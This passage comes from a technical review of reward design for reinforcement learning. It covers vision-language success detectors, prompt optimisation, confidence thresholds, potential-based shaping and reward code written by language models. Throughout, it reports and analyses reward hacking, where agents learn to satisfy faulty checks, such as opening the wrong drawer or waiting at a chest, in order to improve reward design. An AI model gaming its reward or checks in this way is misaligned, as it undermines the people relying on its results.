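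A cosine doesn't indicate where success begins. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, obtained a yes-or-no reward by making the task description compete with the descriptions of other tasks:

$$p=\frac{e^{f(o)\cdot g(\ell)/\tau}}{\sum_{\ell'}e^{f(o)\cdot g(\ell')/\tau}},\qquad r=\mathbb{1}[p>\beta].$$

The sum runs over all the descriptions, including the right one, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if the image fits the description of its own task clearly better than the others. This reward was enough to train agents to find and lift objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android phone. Prompts of the form "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP was trained on captions, which describe pictures and rarely give commands.

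Neither group found much reward hacking. In Baumli and colleagues' experiments, the true reward rose along with the CLIP reward throughout training. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, a blog post about the humanoid experiments, write that they were surprised to see so little reward hacking. Smaller CLIP models had led to behaviour that looked like it, but this disappeared with larger models. The researchers left open whether the reward would withstand stronger optimisation.

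The choice of tasks may have helped. A humanoid that looks as if it is kneeling usually is, but a gripper holding a nut just above a peg looks a lot like a finished assembly.

### A detector that rewards unfinished work

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, tried a much newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, as a success detector on this kind of task. The model received frames from the episode so far and the instruction to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg, and it answered 1 for success or 0 for failure. The researchers queried it at every step and trained a simulated robot arm using only its answers as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task in any of five runs.

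The detector's performance on demonstrations suggests why. It reported success in only 0.6% of the clips in which the nut was on the peg, but in 5.3% of those in which it wasn't, so completing the task made a reward less likely. As with the hallucinated oracle in NetHack, the agent learned to satisfy a faulty check, but this one also missed almost all real successes.

### Rewriting the instruction

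Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, changes only the text of the instruction. It needs three successful demonstrations per task in simulation and ten on a real robot, with the moment of completion marked by a person. A demonstration of 100 frames yields 100 clips, which all start at the first frame and each end at a different one. Most of these clips show the task unfinished and the rest show it completed, so the method has examples of both answers.

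A second VLM, the meta-critic, then improves the instruction in a loop.

1. The detector judges every clip using the current instruction.
2. The meta-critic receives the instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five examples that the detector got wrong. It writes a new instruction.
3. The detector judges the clips again, and the new instruction replaces the old one if it achieves a higher score.

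The score is

$$\widehat{\mathcal O}(p)=\text{TNR}(p)+0.01\cdot\text{TPR}(p),$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the detector correctly rejects under instruction $p$, and TPR is the share of completed ones that it recognises. Going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them adds 0.01, as much as removing a single percentage point of false positives.

Because the score is so lopsided, an instruction that makes the detector answer 0 to everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely finds a better instruction after reaching one like this, so they ran the search ten times per task, with 100 rounds each, and kept the best instruction.

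For PickPlace-Can, in which a robot must put a can into the right container, the original instruction described the scene and the goal. The new one requires the can to be fully seated in a compartment and the gripper to be still and no longer touching it. Other instructions are odder. One for closing a box requires the robot to lift the box off the table, which isn't part of the task. This requirement may match what the camera usually shows at the end of a demonstration, but it would be unreliable if the camera moved. The researchers acknowledge that the method could overfit in this way.

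| Task | Successes recognised, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |

The zeros in the last column come from the same demonstrations that the search used to choose the instruction, so the rate during policy training may well be higher. The number of clips can also be small, since 68.8% matches 11 out of 16 and 6.7% matches 1 out of 15. Every clip comes from a competent demonstration, so the search includes no examples of a dropped can or a robot picking up the wrong object.

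### Why a missed success can cost less than a false one

On PickPlace-Can, Demo2Reward's new instruction eliminated the false positives, but it also made the detector miss almost a third of the real successes. Suppose an early policy succeeds in 20 of 1,000 episodes, and that the rates in the table apply to whole episodes. With the original instruction, the detector rewards all 20 successes and about 256 of the 980 failures, so only 7% of the rewards are for real successes. With the new instruction, it rewards about 14 of the successes and none of the failures. Once the policy succeeds half the time, 79% of the rewards under the original instruction would be for real successes. False positives are therefore most harmful early in training, when few episodes succeed.

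It also matters that the false positives are not random. The original detector tends to report success as soon as the robot picks up the can. If it did so every time, the agent could earn the full reward of 1 just by picking up the can. If the false positives were random, failing would earn 0.26 on average and succeeding would earn 1, so a patient agent would still learn to succeed. The gap would even be slightly larger than with the new instruction, where it is 0.69. Under that instruction, picking up the can earns nothing and finishing earns 0.69 on average, which is less than before but more than anything else the agent can do.

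*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from experiments in the game Montezuma's Revenge. It finds that false positives from simulated reward models do more harm than having no reward model, which amounts to missing every success.

Missed successes do weaken the learning signal, as *RoboReward* notes, and on NutAssembly-Square the signal becomes very weak. If the detector recognises one success in 15 and the policy succeeds in 2% of episodes, the agent gets a reward about once every 750 episodes. In exchange, the optimised instruction removed a false positive rate of only 1.4%. A weight less extreme than 0.01 might have led to a better trade-off.

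### Policies trained with Demo2Reward

In the main experiments, Gumbsch and colleagues queried the detector only once per episode, at the end. The training algorithms also used the demonstrations, so the policy didn't have to learn the task from these sparse rewards alone.

Policies trained with the optimised instructions did better than those trained with the original ones on both PickPlace-Can and NutAssembly-Square. The NutAssembly-Square result is a little surprising because the detector had recognised so few successes in the demonstrations. Either missed successes do very little harm when a policy starts from demonstrations, or the detector recognised more of them during training.

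On four tasks in MetaWorld, another robot simulator, Demo2Reward beat every other VLM reward in the comparison and raised success rates by up to 40%. It performed nearly as well as the true reward on the task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine. RoboReward, which had worked on real robots, produced no useful policies here.

On two tasks, asking the detector to explain its answer, showing it a demonstration, and giving it the full video instead of five frames each led to worse policies. A version with 32 billion parameters was no better than the one with 8 billion.

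Demo2Reward was tested on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, the policy trained with Demo2Reward had a success rate 20% higher than the one trained with the original instruction, and it matched a policy trained on the true reward. The result is encouraging, but the task was fairly easy because the robot was already holding the lid when each episode began.

### A simpler remedy: demanding confidence

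In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced false positives without changing the prompt. They count an episode as a success only if the model assigns the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. Without this threshold, on 40 episodes that they had labelled by hand, the model answered "yes" for 15 of 22 successes but also for 8 of 18 failures, so about a third of its reported successes were false.

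The remedy suits their method particularly well. A world model generates 500 imagined episodes per task, the reward model picks out the successes, and the policy learns to imitate them. Missing a success leaves the policy with one fewer episode to imitate, while mislabelling a failure as a success trains it to imitate that failure. Over two rounds of training, the average success rate on five real-robot tasks rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for imitating only the successful real episodes. These results don't isolate the threshold's contribution. Guo and colleagues had also fine-tuned their reward model on labelled robot episodes rather than using it as released.

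A threshold can remove answers about which the model is unsure. It can't remove mistakes that the model makes with confidence.

### When success and failure rise together

Confident mistakes can also be hard to notice, because the policy may be improving at the same time. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of several. The reward was the probability of success predicted by Robometer, a model trained on robot videos and comparisons between them. The table shows how often the policy opened the middle drawer and how often it opened a wrong one instead.

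| Reward used for training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with Robometer looks successful if only the success rate is considered. RoboReward, which learned to give progress scores, had the same effect in simulation, where wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points and successes by only 5.9.

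Testing Robometer on the initial policy's episodes would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. For wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then produces an episode $\tau$ with probability

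$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Episodes with a high reward become more common at the expense of the others. For an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, the initial rate of growth is

$$\frac{\partial\log p_\beta(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r],$$

with both averages taken over the initial policy's episodes. An outcome grows if its reward is above average. It doesn't need to beat success.

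Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. The two outcomes score 0.32 and 0.29 above the overall average, so the formula predicts that they will initially become more common at nearly the same relative rate. Ranking success highest does not make a reward safe when most of the policy's behavior scores much lower than both outcomes.

This gives a test that researchers can run before training. They let the initial policy act for a few hundred episodes, label the outcomes and check whether any undesirable outcome scores above the episodes it could replace. It could usually replace any episode, but sometimes only a subset. In one stacking task, for example, the policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. The test predicted correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and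 they made seven of the predictions before training. For the stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would make wrong stacks more common. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each episode, they put every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, render the images again and have Robometer score the new images. The wrong drawer then appears in its original position, so opening it further no longer looks like progress. In the initial policy's episodes, this lowers the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, which is below the new overall average of 0.27. With this reward, the policy opened the right drawer in 31.3% of simulated episodes and the wrong one in 16.0%, almost the same as with the true reward. The benefit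 carried over to the robot, but the fix needs a simulator because it is harder to move a real drawer back in recorded images.

Adding a few wrong-object failures to Demo2Reward's clips would let its search penalise instructions that reward them.

### VLMeg: asking only about promising episodes

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLMeg, a system designed to avoid false verdicts by being selective about what the model has to judge.

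1. At the start of an episode, a video generator receives the first camera image and produces a video of the robot completing the task from there. The researchers have adapted the generator to the task with three to five expert videos.
2. During the episode, a small network compares each camera image with the final part of the generated video. If the similarity never reaches 0.95, the episode counts as a failure and the VLM isn't queried.
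3. Otherwise, VLMeg selects the image most similar to the generated success. GPT-5.5 receives this image, the first image of the episode and the last frame of the generated video, and answers 1 or 0.

The selected image need not be the last one, in which the arm may be blocking the view. The gate also saves queries early in training, when few episodes come close to success. Its drawback is that a robot may get no credit for completing the task in a way that looks different from the expert videos.

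To show that reference images help, Liu and colleagues tested the VLM on 20 images of a faucet task, half of them successes. In the failures, the arm was in the right place but hadn't touched the faucet. The VLM's accuracy was 100% with the reference images and 42% without them. The difference is striking, but it comes from one task and very few images.

The 100% result did not hold on a second set of 20 images, in which the arm was in a different position from the one in the expert videos but didn't hide anything. The VLM recognised only 20% of the successes and correctly rejected 80% of the failures, so it answered "no" 80% of the time whether or not the task was complete. This is a good reason to choose the image carefully, and it suggests that the model based its answers partly on the arm instead of the faucet.

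Success is too rare at first for these verdicts to be enough, so VLMeg adds an exploration reward:

$$r_t=r_{\text{expl},t}+10\,b,$$

where $b$ is the verdict on the whole episode, added at every step. The exploration reward pays the agent for getting closer to the next stage of the generated video and for matching later frames than it has matched before.

Liu and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 12 MetaWorld tasks, and VLMeg beat the other five VLM rewards, including RoboReward and Robometer, on every task. Its lead was largest on tasks that require precision. On easier tasks, such as closing a door, several of the other methods also did well. Training for 300,000 steps took 6.6 hours with VLMeg and 5.2 hours with RoboReward.

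On a real robot, VLMeg outperformed RoboReward at closing a drawer, putting an apple on a plate and stacking cubes. People intervened to help the robot during training with both methods, but less and less often with VLMeg. RoboReward did not reliably distinguish near misses from successes, and the robot continued to need frequent help.

Removing parts of the system showed that it needs all of them. Without the VLM, the agent could earn a high reward by imitating the expert's arm movements without moving the object. Without the exploration reward, the agent learned too slowly. When the VLM judged the last image of every episode instead of the selected ones, its accuracy fell and the policies got worse.

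### Judging success or estimating progress

Liu and colleagues argue more broadly that VLMs should judge success instead of estimating progress as a number, because VLMs are naturally suited to answering questions about images. Their results don't establish this, because VLMeg differs from the progress models in several other ways.

- It uses GPT-5.5, while RoboReward and Robometer use much smaller open models. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with an open model of 8 billion parameters, VLMeg did far worse.
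- It has an exploration reward based on expert videos. Only one of the other methods used those videos at all.
- Its prompts contain advice for each task. The one for pressing a button warns that the button may have moved without being fully pressed.
- For four of the five other methods, the researchers computed a reward and then assigned the same value to every step of the episode. Such a reward can't show the agent which steps helped.

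VLMeg's exploration reward measures progress along a video. This reward guides the agent, and the VLM checks the result. The design seems sensible, but it is hardly an argument against progress rewards, since VLMeg relies on one.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest counterevidence in *SOLE-R1*, which shows that an 8-billion-parameter VLM can learn to estimate progress well enough to train a robot from scratch. They fine-tuned the model to describe what has changed in a robot video at each step and then estimate progress. With these estimates as the only reward and no demonstrations, policies that started from random behaviour reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks.

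Their results also support part of Liu and colleagues' argument. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro estimated progress without special training, policies reached 50% success on only seven and five tasks, respectively. These failures were mainly due to reward hacking, with high estimated progress but a low true success rate. When SOLE-R1 failed, by contrast, its scores usually reflected the robot's lack of success but were too flat or noisy to guide its next actions.

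SOLE-R1's training data seems to matter more than the form of its answer. Schroeder and colleagues included demonstrations with randomly inserted actions and calculated progress from the actual positions of the objects. When they instead trained the model on expert behaviour and simple reversals of it, reward hacking increased considerably, because the model gave too much credit to states that only looked close to the goal.

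Converting scores to yes-or-no rewards doesn't fix an inaccurate reward model either. Gumbsch and colleagues did this with RoboReward's scores on two tasks, and the policies still didn't succeed consistently. Luo and colleagues used Robometer as a success detector in their drawer experiment. With the threshold from Robometer's own training recipe, it labeled 89% of wrong-drawer failures as successes, but only 73% of real successes.

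A fair comparison would give the same VLM the same reference images and exploration reward, and ask it for a yes or no in some runs and a percentage in others. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Schroeder and colleagues ran that experiment.

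## Comparison with hand-designed reward shaping

A vision-language annotator replaces work that people have long done by hand. To make a task with a sparse reward learnable, people add rewards for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. They mostly do this by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

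### What a hand-written reward needs

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, the hand-written baseline for a simulated kitchen adds up two distances and puts a minus sign in front:

$$r=-\lVert x_{\text{gripper}}-x_{\text{handle}}\rVert-\lVert x_{\text{object}}-x_{\text{target}}\rVert .$$

A hand-designed reward for opening a drawer can be the negative sum, in metres, of the gripper's distance from the handle and the distance the drawer still has to move. If the drawer has to move 20 cm and the gripper starts 30 cm from the handle, the reward is −0.5. It rises to −0.2 when the gripper reaches the handle and to 0 when the drawer is open with the gripper still there. Every centimetre of progress increases the reward, so the agent gets a useful learning signal long before its first success.

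The formula needs the exact positions of the gripper, the handle and the drawer at every step. A simulator can supply them, but a real robot has to estimate them from its sensors. The designer also has to know a good way to do the task, since the first term rewards going to the handle even if the arm could open the drawer some other way.

For a task like SENSEI's KeyChest, a designer might give a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for reaching the chest with it and 1 for opening the chest. Computing these rewards requires access to the agent's inventory and position, and a record of which bonuses the agent has already received in the episode. Without that record, an agent that can drop the key could receive 0.2 each time it picked the key up again.

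### The circling bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent ended up circling its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and could ride the other half without a penalty.

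The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the bicycle problem to a short row of states. Each step gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn $(3-1)-1=1$. Without discounting, an agent can move back and forth forever and collect unlimited reward without reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step in the wrong direction, the same round trip earns $-2$, as it did before the shaping.

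### Why potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Their theorem states that adding $F$ to the task reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever scores the designer chose. They also proved a converse. For any shaping reward that does not have this form, there is some environment and task reward in which it changes the best policy. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no other safe choice.

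The reason is that nearly all the payments cancel. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the shaped return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\;-\;\Phi(s_0)\;+\;\gamma^T\Phi(s_T).$$

The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second step subtracts it. The second step also adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, which the third subtracts. The sum telescopes in this way, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states.

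If terminal states have a potential of zero, the last term vanishes. If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the term towards zero, provided the potentials are bounded. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the agent starts. It changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Klassen's slides prove the theorem using the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of what follows it. The proof also covers states in the middle of an episode. Under any policy, the shaped value of an action equals its original value minus $\Phi(s)$, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

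The requirement that terminal states have zero potential is easy to overlook. If the last state keeps its potential, ending the episode there adds an extra $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ to the agent's return. For example, an agent that dies beside a chest would receive more reward the more promising the chest looked.

### The agent at the chest

SENSEI's agent, when it trained on the semantic reward alone, hovered at the chest without opening it. A simplified calculation shows that adding a task reward need not solve this. Suppose the semantic reward is 0.1 for every step the agent stands at the chest with the key, the task reward is 1 for opening the chest, and opening it ends the episode. With a discount rate of 0.99, waiting forever is worth

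$$0.1\,(1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots)=\frac{0.1}{1-0.99}=10 .$$

Opening the chest earns a reward of 1. Each step of waiting earns a semantic reward of 0.1 and reduces the value of opening the chest later by only 1%, or 0.01, so the agent keeps waiting and never opens it. Any semantic reward above 0.01 per step has the same effect.

If the same 0.1 is instead the potential of standing at the chest, and the potential is zero once the episode has ended, each step of waiting gives a reward of $0.99\times0.1-0.1=-0.001$. The discounted sum of these rewards over an endless wait is −0.1. Opening the chest gives a reward of $1+0-0.1=0.9$.

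| | Wait forever | Open the chest | Advantage of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With 0.1 per step added | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| With 0.1 as a potential | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The potential still attracts the agent to the chest, because arriving from a state with zero potential gives a shaping reward of 0.099. If the agent then walks away again, it loses 0.1, which is 0.099 after one step of discounting, so the total shaping reward for the detour is zero.

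### What the theorem doesn't promise

The guarantee preserves the best policy for the task reward, but it doesn't correct flaws in that reward. A potential-based version of Motif's reward, for example, would have left hallucinating the oracle just as attractive as before. Without a task reward, every policy has the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the return can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. RL-VLM-F, which trains only on its fitted reward, and SENSEI's exploration phase therefore can't simply switch to potentials.

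The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn quickly. Suppose the potential at the chest is 2 instead of 0.1. The total return from opening the chest is still exactly 1 higher than from waiting forever, but opening it now gives an immediate reward of −1, while waiting gives −0.02 per step. An agent that has just discovered how to open the chest may well judge that opening it is worse than waiting. To avoid this, designers keep the potential smaller than the reward for success.

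Discounting can also hide slow progress by making the shaping reward negative. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that raises the potential from 0.8 to 0.805 in one step receives $0.99\times0.805-0.8\approx-0.003$. This is better than the −0.008 it would receive for standing still, but the agent has to try both to learn the difference.

According to Klassen's slides, the best potential would be the value function of the best policy, because learning would then be easy. For a grid in which a move succeeds 80% of the time, the slides give a rough estimate of the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Klissarov and colleagues compared Motif's reward to a value function. If the comparison is right, it would be natural to use such a reward as a potential, since a value function describes how promising a state is and isn't meant to be given as a reward at every visit.

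*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler, direct reward shaping, which is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

### Experts who rewarded drinking

Booth and colleagues found much the same error as in the 1990s bicycle example among 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it became thirsty with a probability of 10%.

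The participants chose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of them submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these reward functions worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones.

One participant assigned a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. This is a defensible ranking of states, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. In the worst layout, the food is nine steps from the water. An agent can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns about 10. It then loses about 9 on the walk to the water and earns at most 2.7 on the way back. The trip therefore earns less than 4 over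 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, compared with up to 0.3 per step for staying at the water.

Booth and colleagues traced such errors to a habit of judging how good each state is by itself. While they worked, 83% of the experts did this aloud, and only 30% mentioned that the agent adds rewards up over time. The annotators in Motif and SENSEI are likewise asked which message or image is better, not what an agent would do to see it as often as possible. The chest problem is thus the same error the human experts made, and it arises in the automated systems because their annotators are asked the same kind of question.

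The experts also kept adjusting rewards that already worked. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and chose a final one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one standard training algorithm. Almost everyone added intermediate rewards, although the available algorithms could learn the task without any.

In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, a reward's rank at one discount rate barely predicted its rank at another. With one reward function, agents were fed for more than four times as many steps at a discount rate of 0.8 as at 0.99. The chest example shows how this can happen. The semantic reward that ruins the task at 0.99 would be harmless at 0.8, because waiting forever would be worth $0.1/0.2=0.5$, less than the 1 for opening the chest.

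### Reward code written by language models

A language model can also write the reward shaping. In Eureka (Ma et al., 2024), GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots as code. An evolutionary search tested hundreds of candidates in parallel GPU simulations and kept improving the better ones. Text2Reward, also from 2024, generated dense reward code from a task description and a compact summary of the environment's variables.

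Eureka's search selects for performance but reveals little about why a reward fails. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied such failures, mainly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and sparse rewards. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward as a Python function that could read the agent's position, what it was carrying and a text description of the latest event. In the refined version, the agent trained on this function for 500 episodes, then Haiku received the results, with warnings about likely faults, and revised the code up to three times. Final training lasted 3,000 episodes, with ten runs per condition. The table gives average success rates.

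| Task | No shaping | Code, first attempt | Code, refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8: fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor: find a key along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup: open a door, pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap: cross a strip of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
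| FourRooms: find a goal in one of four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped on tasks that included events such as picking up a key. On the two tasks that only require finding a route, every shaped reward, including the hand-written one, did worse than the unshaped reward.

The most damaging fault was giving a reward at every step. One function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each step forward, so 50 steps earned as much as reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Another function gave 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, but also 0.01 per step for holding the key. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, holding the key forever is worth 1, about the same as the goal. After 500 episodes with this function, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. Haiku's first revision removed the per-step reward and added a bonus for exploring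 further, and success rose to 67%.

The other common fault was misreading the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions. These errors disappeared when the prompt fully described the interface.

On DoorKey, most first attempts at a reward function produced agents that either nearly solved the task or failed. When Wang and colleagues combined five reward functions with five random training seeds, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success.

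Whether the diagnosis caused the improvement is less clear. When the prompt gave only the success rate and average reward, Haiku's revisions reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common faults, but no diagnosis of the current function, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter test, the researchers also put the full interface description and the warnings into the first prompt, and they repeated this with two stronger models on both tasks. Claude Opus 5 then reached 84.2% on KeyCorridor at the first attempt and 99.9% after refinement, while Haiku got slightly worse with refinement. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A clear description of the interface and a short list of warnings seem to account for much of the improvement.

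The automatic diagnosis could also do harm. It warned of reward hacking whenever the average reward was high and the success rate low. Simulated running tasks have no success signal, so their success rate was always zero and the warning appeared every time. Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, a one-legged runner, the return was then 525, compared with 882 after equally long training with the standard reward.

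### A vision-language model's preferences as a potential

None of that code was potential-based. VLM-PBRS, the method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, combines the theorem with labels from a VLM. It fits a reward model $r_\psi$ to comparisons of images, as RL-VLM-F does, but uses the output as a potential:

$$\Phi(s)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if } s \text{ is terminal}\\ 0.9\,\sigma(r_\psi(s))&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

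The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the potential always stays below the task reward of 1. The reward model changes as new labels arrive, but the guarantee also holds for potentials that change over time.

The researchers compared this method with one that adds the reward model's output directly to the task reward. The comparison is the most direct test of the chest argument so far, because both methods learn from comparisons by the same VLMs. These were small open models, with 16 billion parameters for the first four tasks and 8 billion for the rest. The middle column shows how often they preferred the correct image in a separate test, where always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5%.

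| Task | Correct labels | Reward added directly | Used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59% | Hindered learning | Beat the hand-written reward |
| Open a window | 55% | Helped | Helped |
| Open a drawer | 48% | Worse than the task reward alone | Helped slightly |
| Open a door | 49% | Worse than the task reward alone | Helped slightly |
| Open a microwave | 75% | Helped | Helped |
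| Turn on a burner | 70% | Hindered learning | Helped |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | Hindered learning | Helped |

The direct reward failed on the burner task with 70% correct labels but worked on the window task with 55%, so more accurate labels did not make it reliable. When the same kind of judgement was used as a shaping potential, the agent never did worse than with the task reward alone.

Labels for the drawer and door tasks were no better than chance. On the first four tasks, the annotator picked the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever it showed. In the original RL-VLM-F experiments, an agent did learn to open a drawer, but those experiments used a larger model and a clearer view of the scene.

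To find out how accurate the labels need to be, the researchers replaced the VLM with the simulator's measurements and flipped a fixed share of the answers. On the door task, learning clearly sped up once 60% of the labels were right. Even agents trained with only wrong labels eventually overtook those trained on the task reward alone, though they started more slowly. The researchers suspect that the shaping made the agents explore more. This is plausible, because an agent that stays in a state with positive potential receives a small penalty at every step, which pushes it to try something else.

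Comparisons with expert-written rewards give mixed results. On most tasks, agents still learned faster with the hand-written dense reward, which uses exact positions and is available from the first step, than with VLM-PBRS. On the button task, the hand-written reward led to a worse final policy because it isn't potential-based and its intermediate rewards competed with the task. In SENSEI, an oracle annotator that also used exact positions outperformed GPT-4. But Motif's agent got a higher game score than an agent trained directly on the score, so a hand-written reward is not a reliable upper limit on performance.

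### Potentials for language agents

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to training language models on household and science tasks in text-based environments. For each task, a model turns one successful example into a list of milestones, each with a score between 0 and 1. During training, a frozen Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters decides which milestone the agent has reached, and that milestone's score is the potential.

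Zhao and colleagues tested seven models, which correctly identified which of two situations was further along 92.5% of the time on average. Their accuracy at finding the right milestone was lower, at 74.7%.

Zhao and colleagues then deliberately gave up the guarantee. They compute the change in potential with the usual discount $\gamma$ but add the changes up with a smaller one, $\gamma\rho$, where $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The potential of the state $k$ steps ahead then keeps a weight of

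$$\gamma(1-\rho)(\gamma\rho)^{k-1},$$

which is zero only if $\rho=1$. With $\rho=0.5$, walking to the chest and away again earns $0.099-0.495\times0.1\approx0.05$ instead of nothing. In return, two attempts with the same outcome can receive different credit depending on how they got there.

The baseline was GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and here used only their final outcomes. The success rate rose in all six combinations of agent and environment, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The largest gain took a 7-billion-parameter agent from 66.4% to 74.7% on the science tasks. Part of the gain may come from crediting each step separately, since the baseline gave every action in an attempt the same credit. The comparison doesn't show whether a true potential, with $\rho=1$, would have done worse.

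### Choosing between them

| Approach | Information needed | Work for people | Ease of inspection | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written dense reward | Exact state and a known route to the goal | Writing and tuning for each task | Readable, but its effects are hard to foresee | Loops, or a bonus worth more than the goal |
| Reward code from a language model | The same variables, described in words | Describing the interface and checking the code | The same | Payments at every step, misread variables |
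| Reward model fitted to labels | Captions or images, and a prompt | Choosing the data, the view and the prompt | Only by testing it on examples | Repeated payment for states that look good |
| The same model as a potential | The same, plus a sound task reward | The same | The same | Little or no speed-up |
| A VLM's verdict as the reward | Images or video, and an instruction | Testing and rewording the instruction | Verdicts can be checked one by one | False positives |

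Having a language model write the reward function as code is by far the cheapest way to involve one. The 466 model calls that Wang and colleagues recorded cost an estimated \$9.49, against \$1,200 for SENSEI's Robodesk labels. Most of the expense comes from the trial runs that test whether the code works. Reward code is a sensible first choice when the environment provides the necessary variables. When only images are available, fitting a reward model to a VLM's labels is usually less work.

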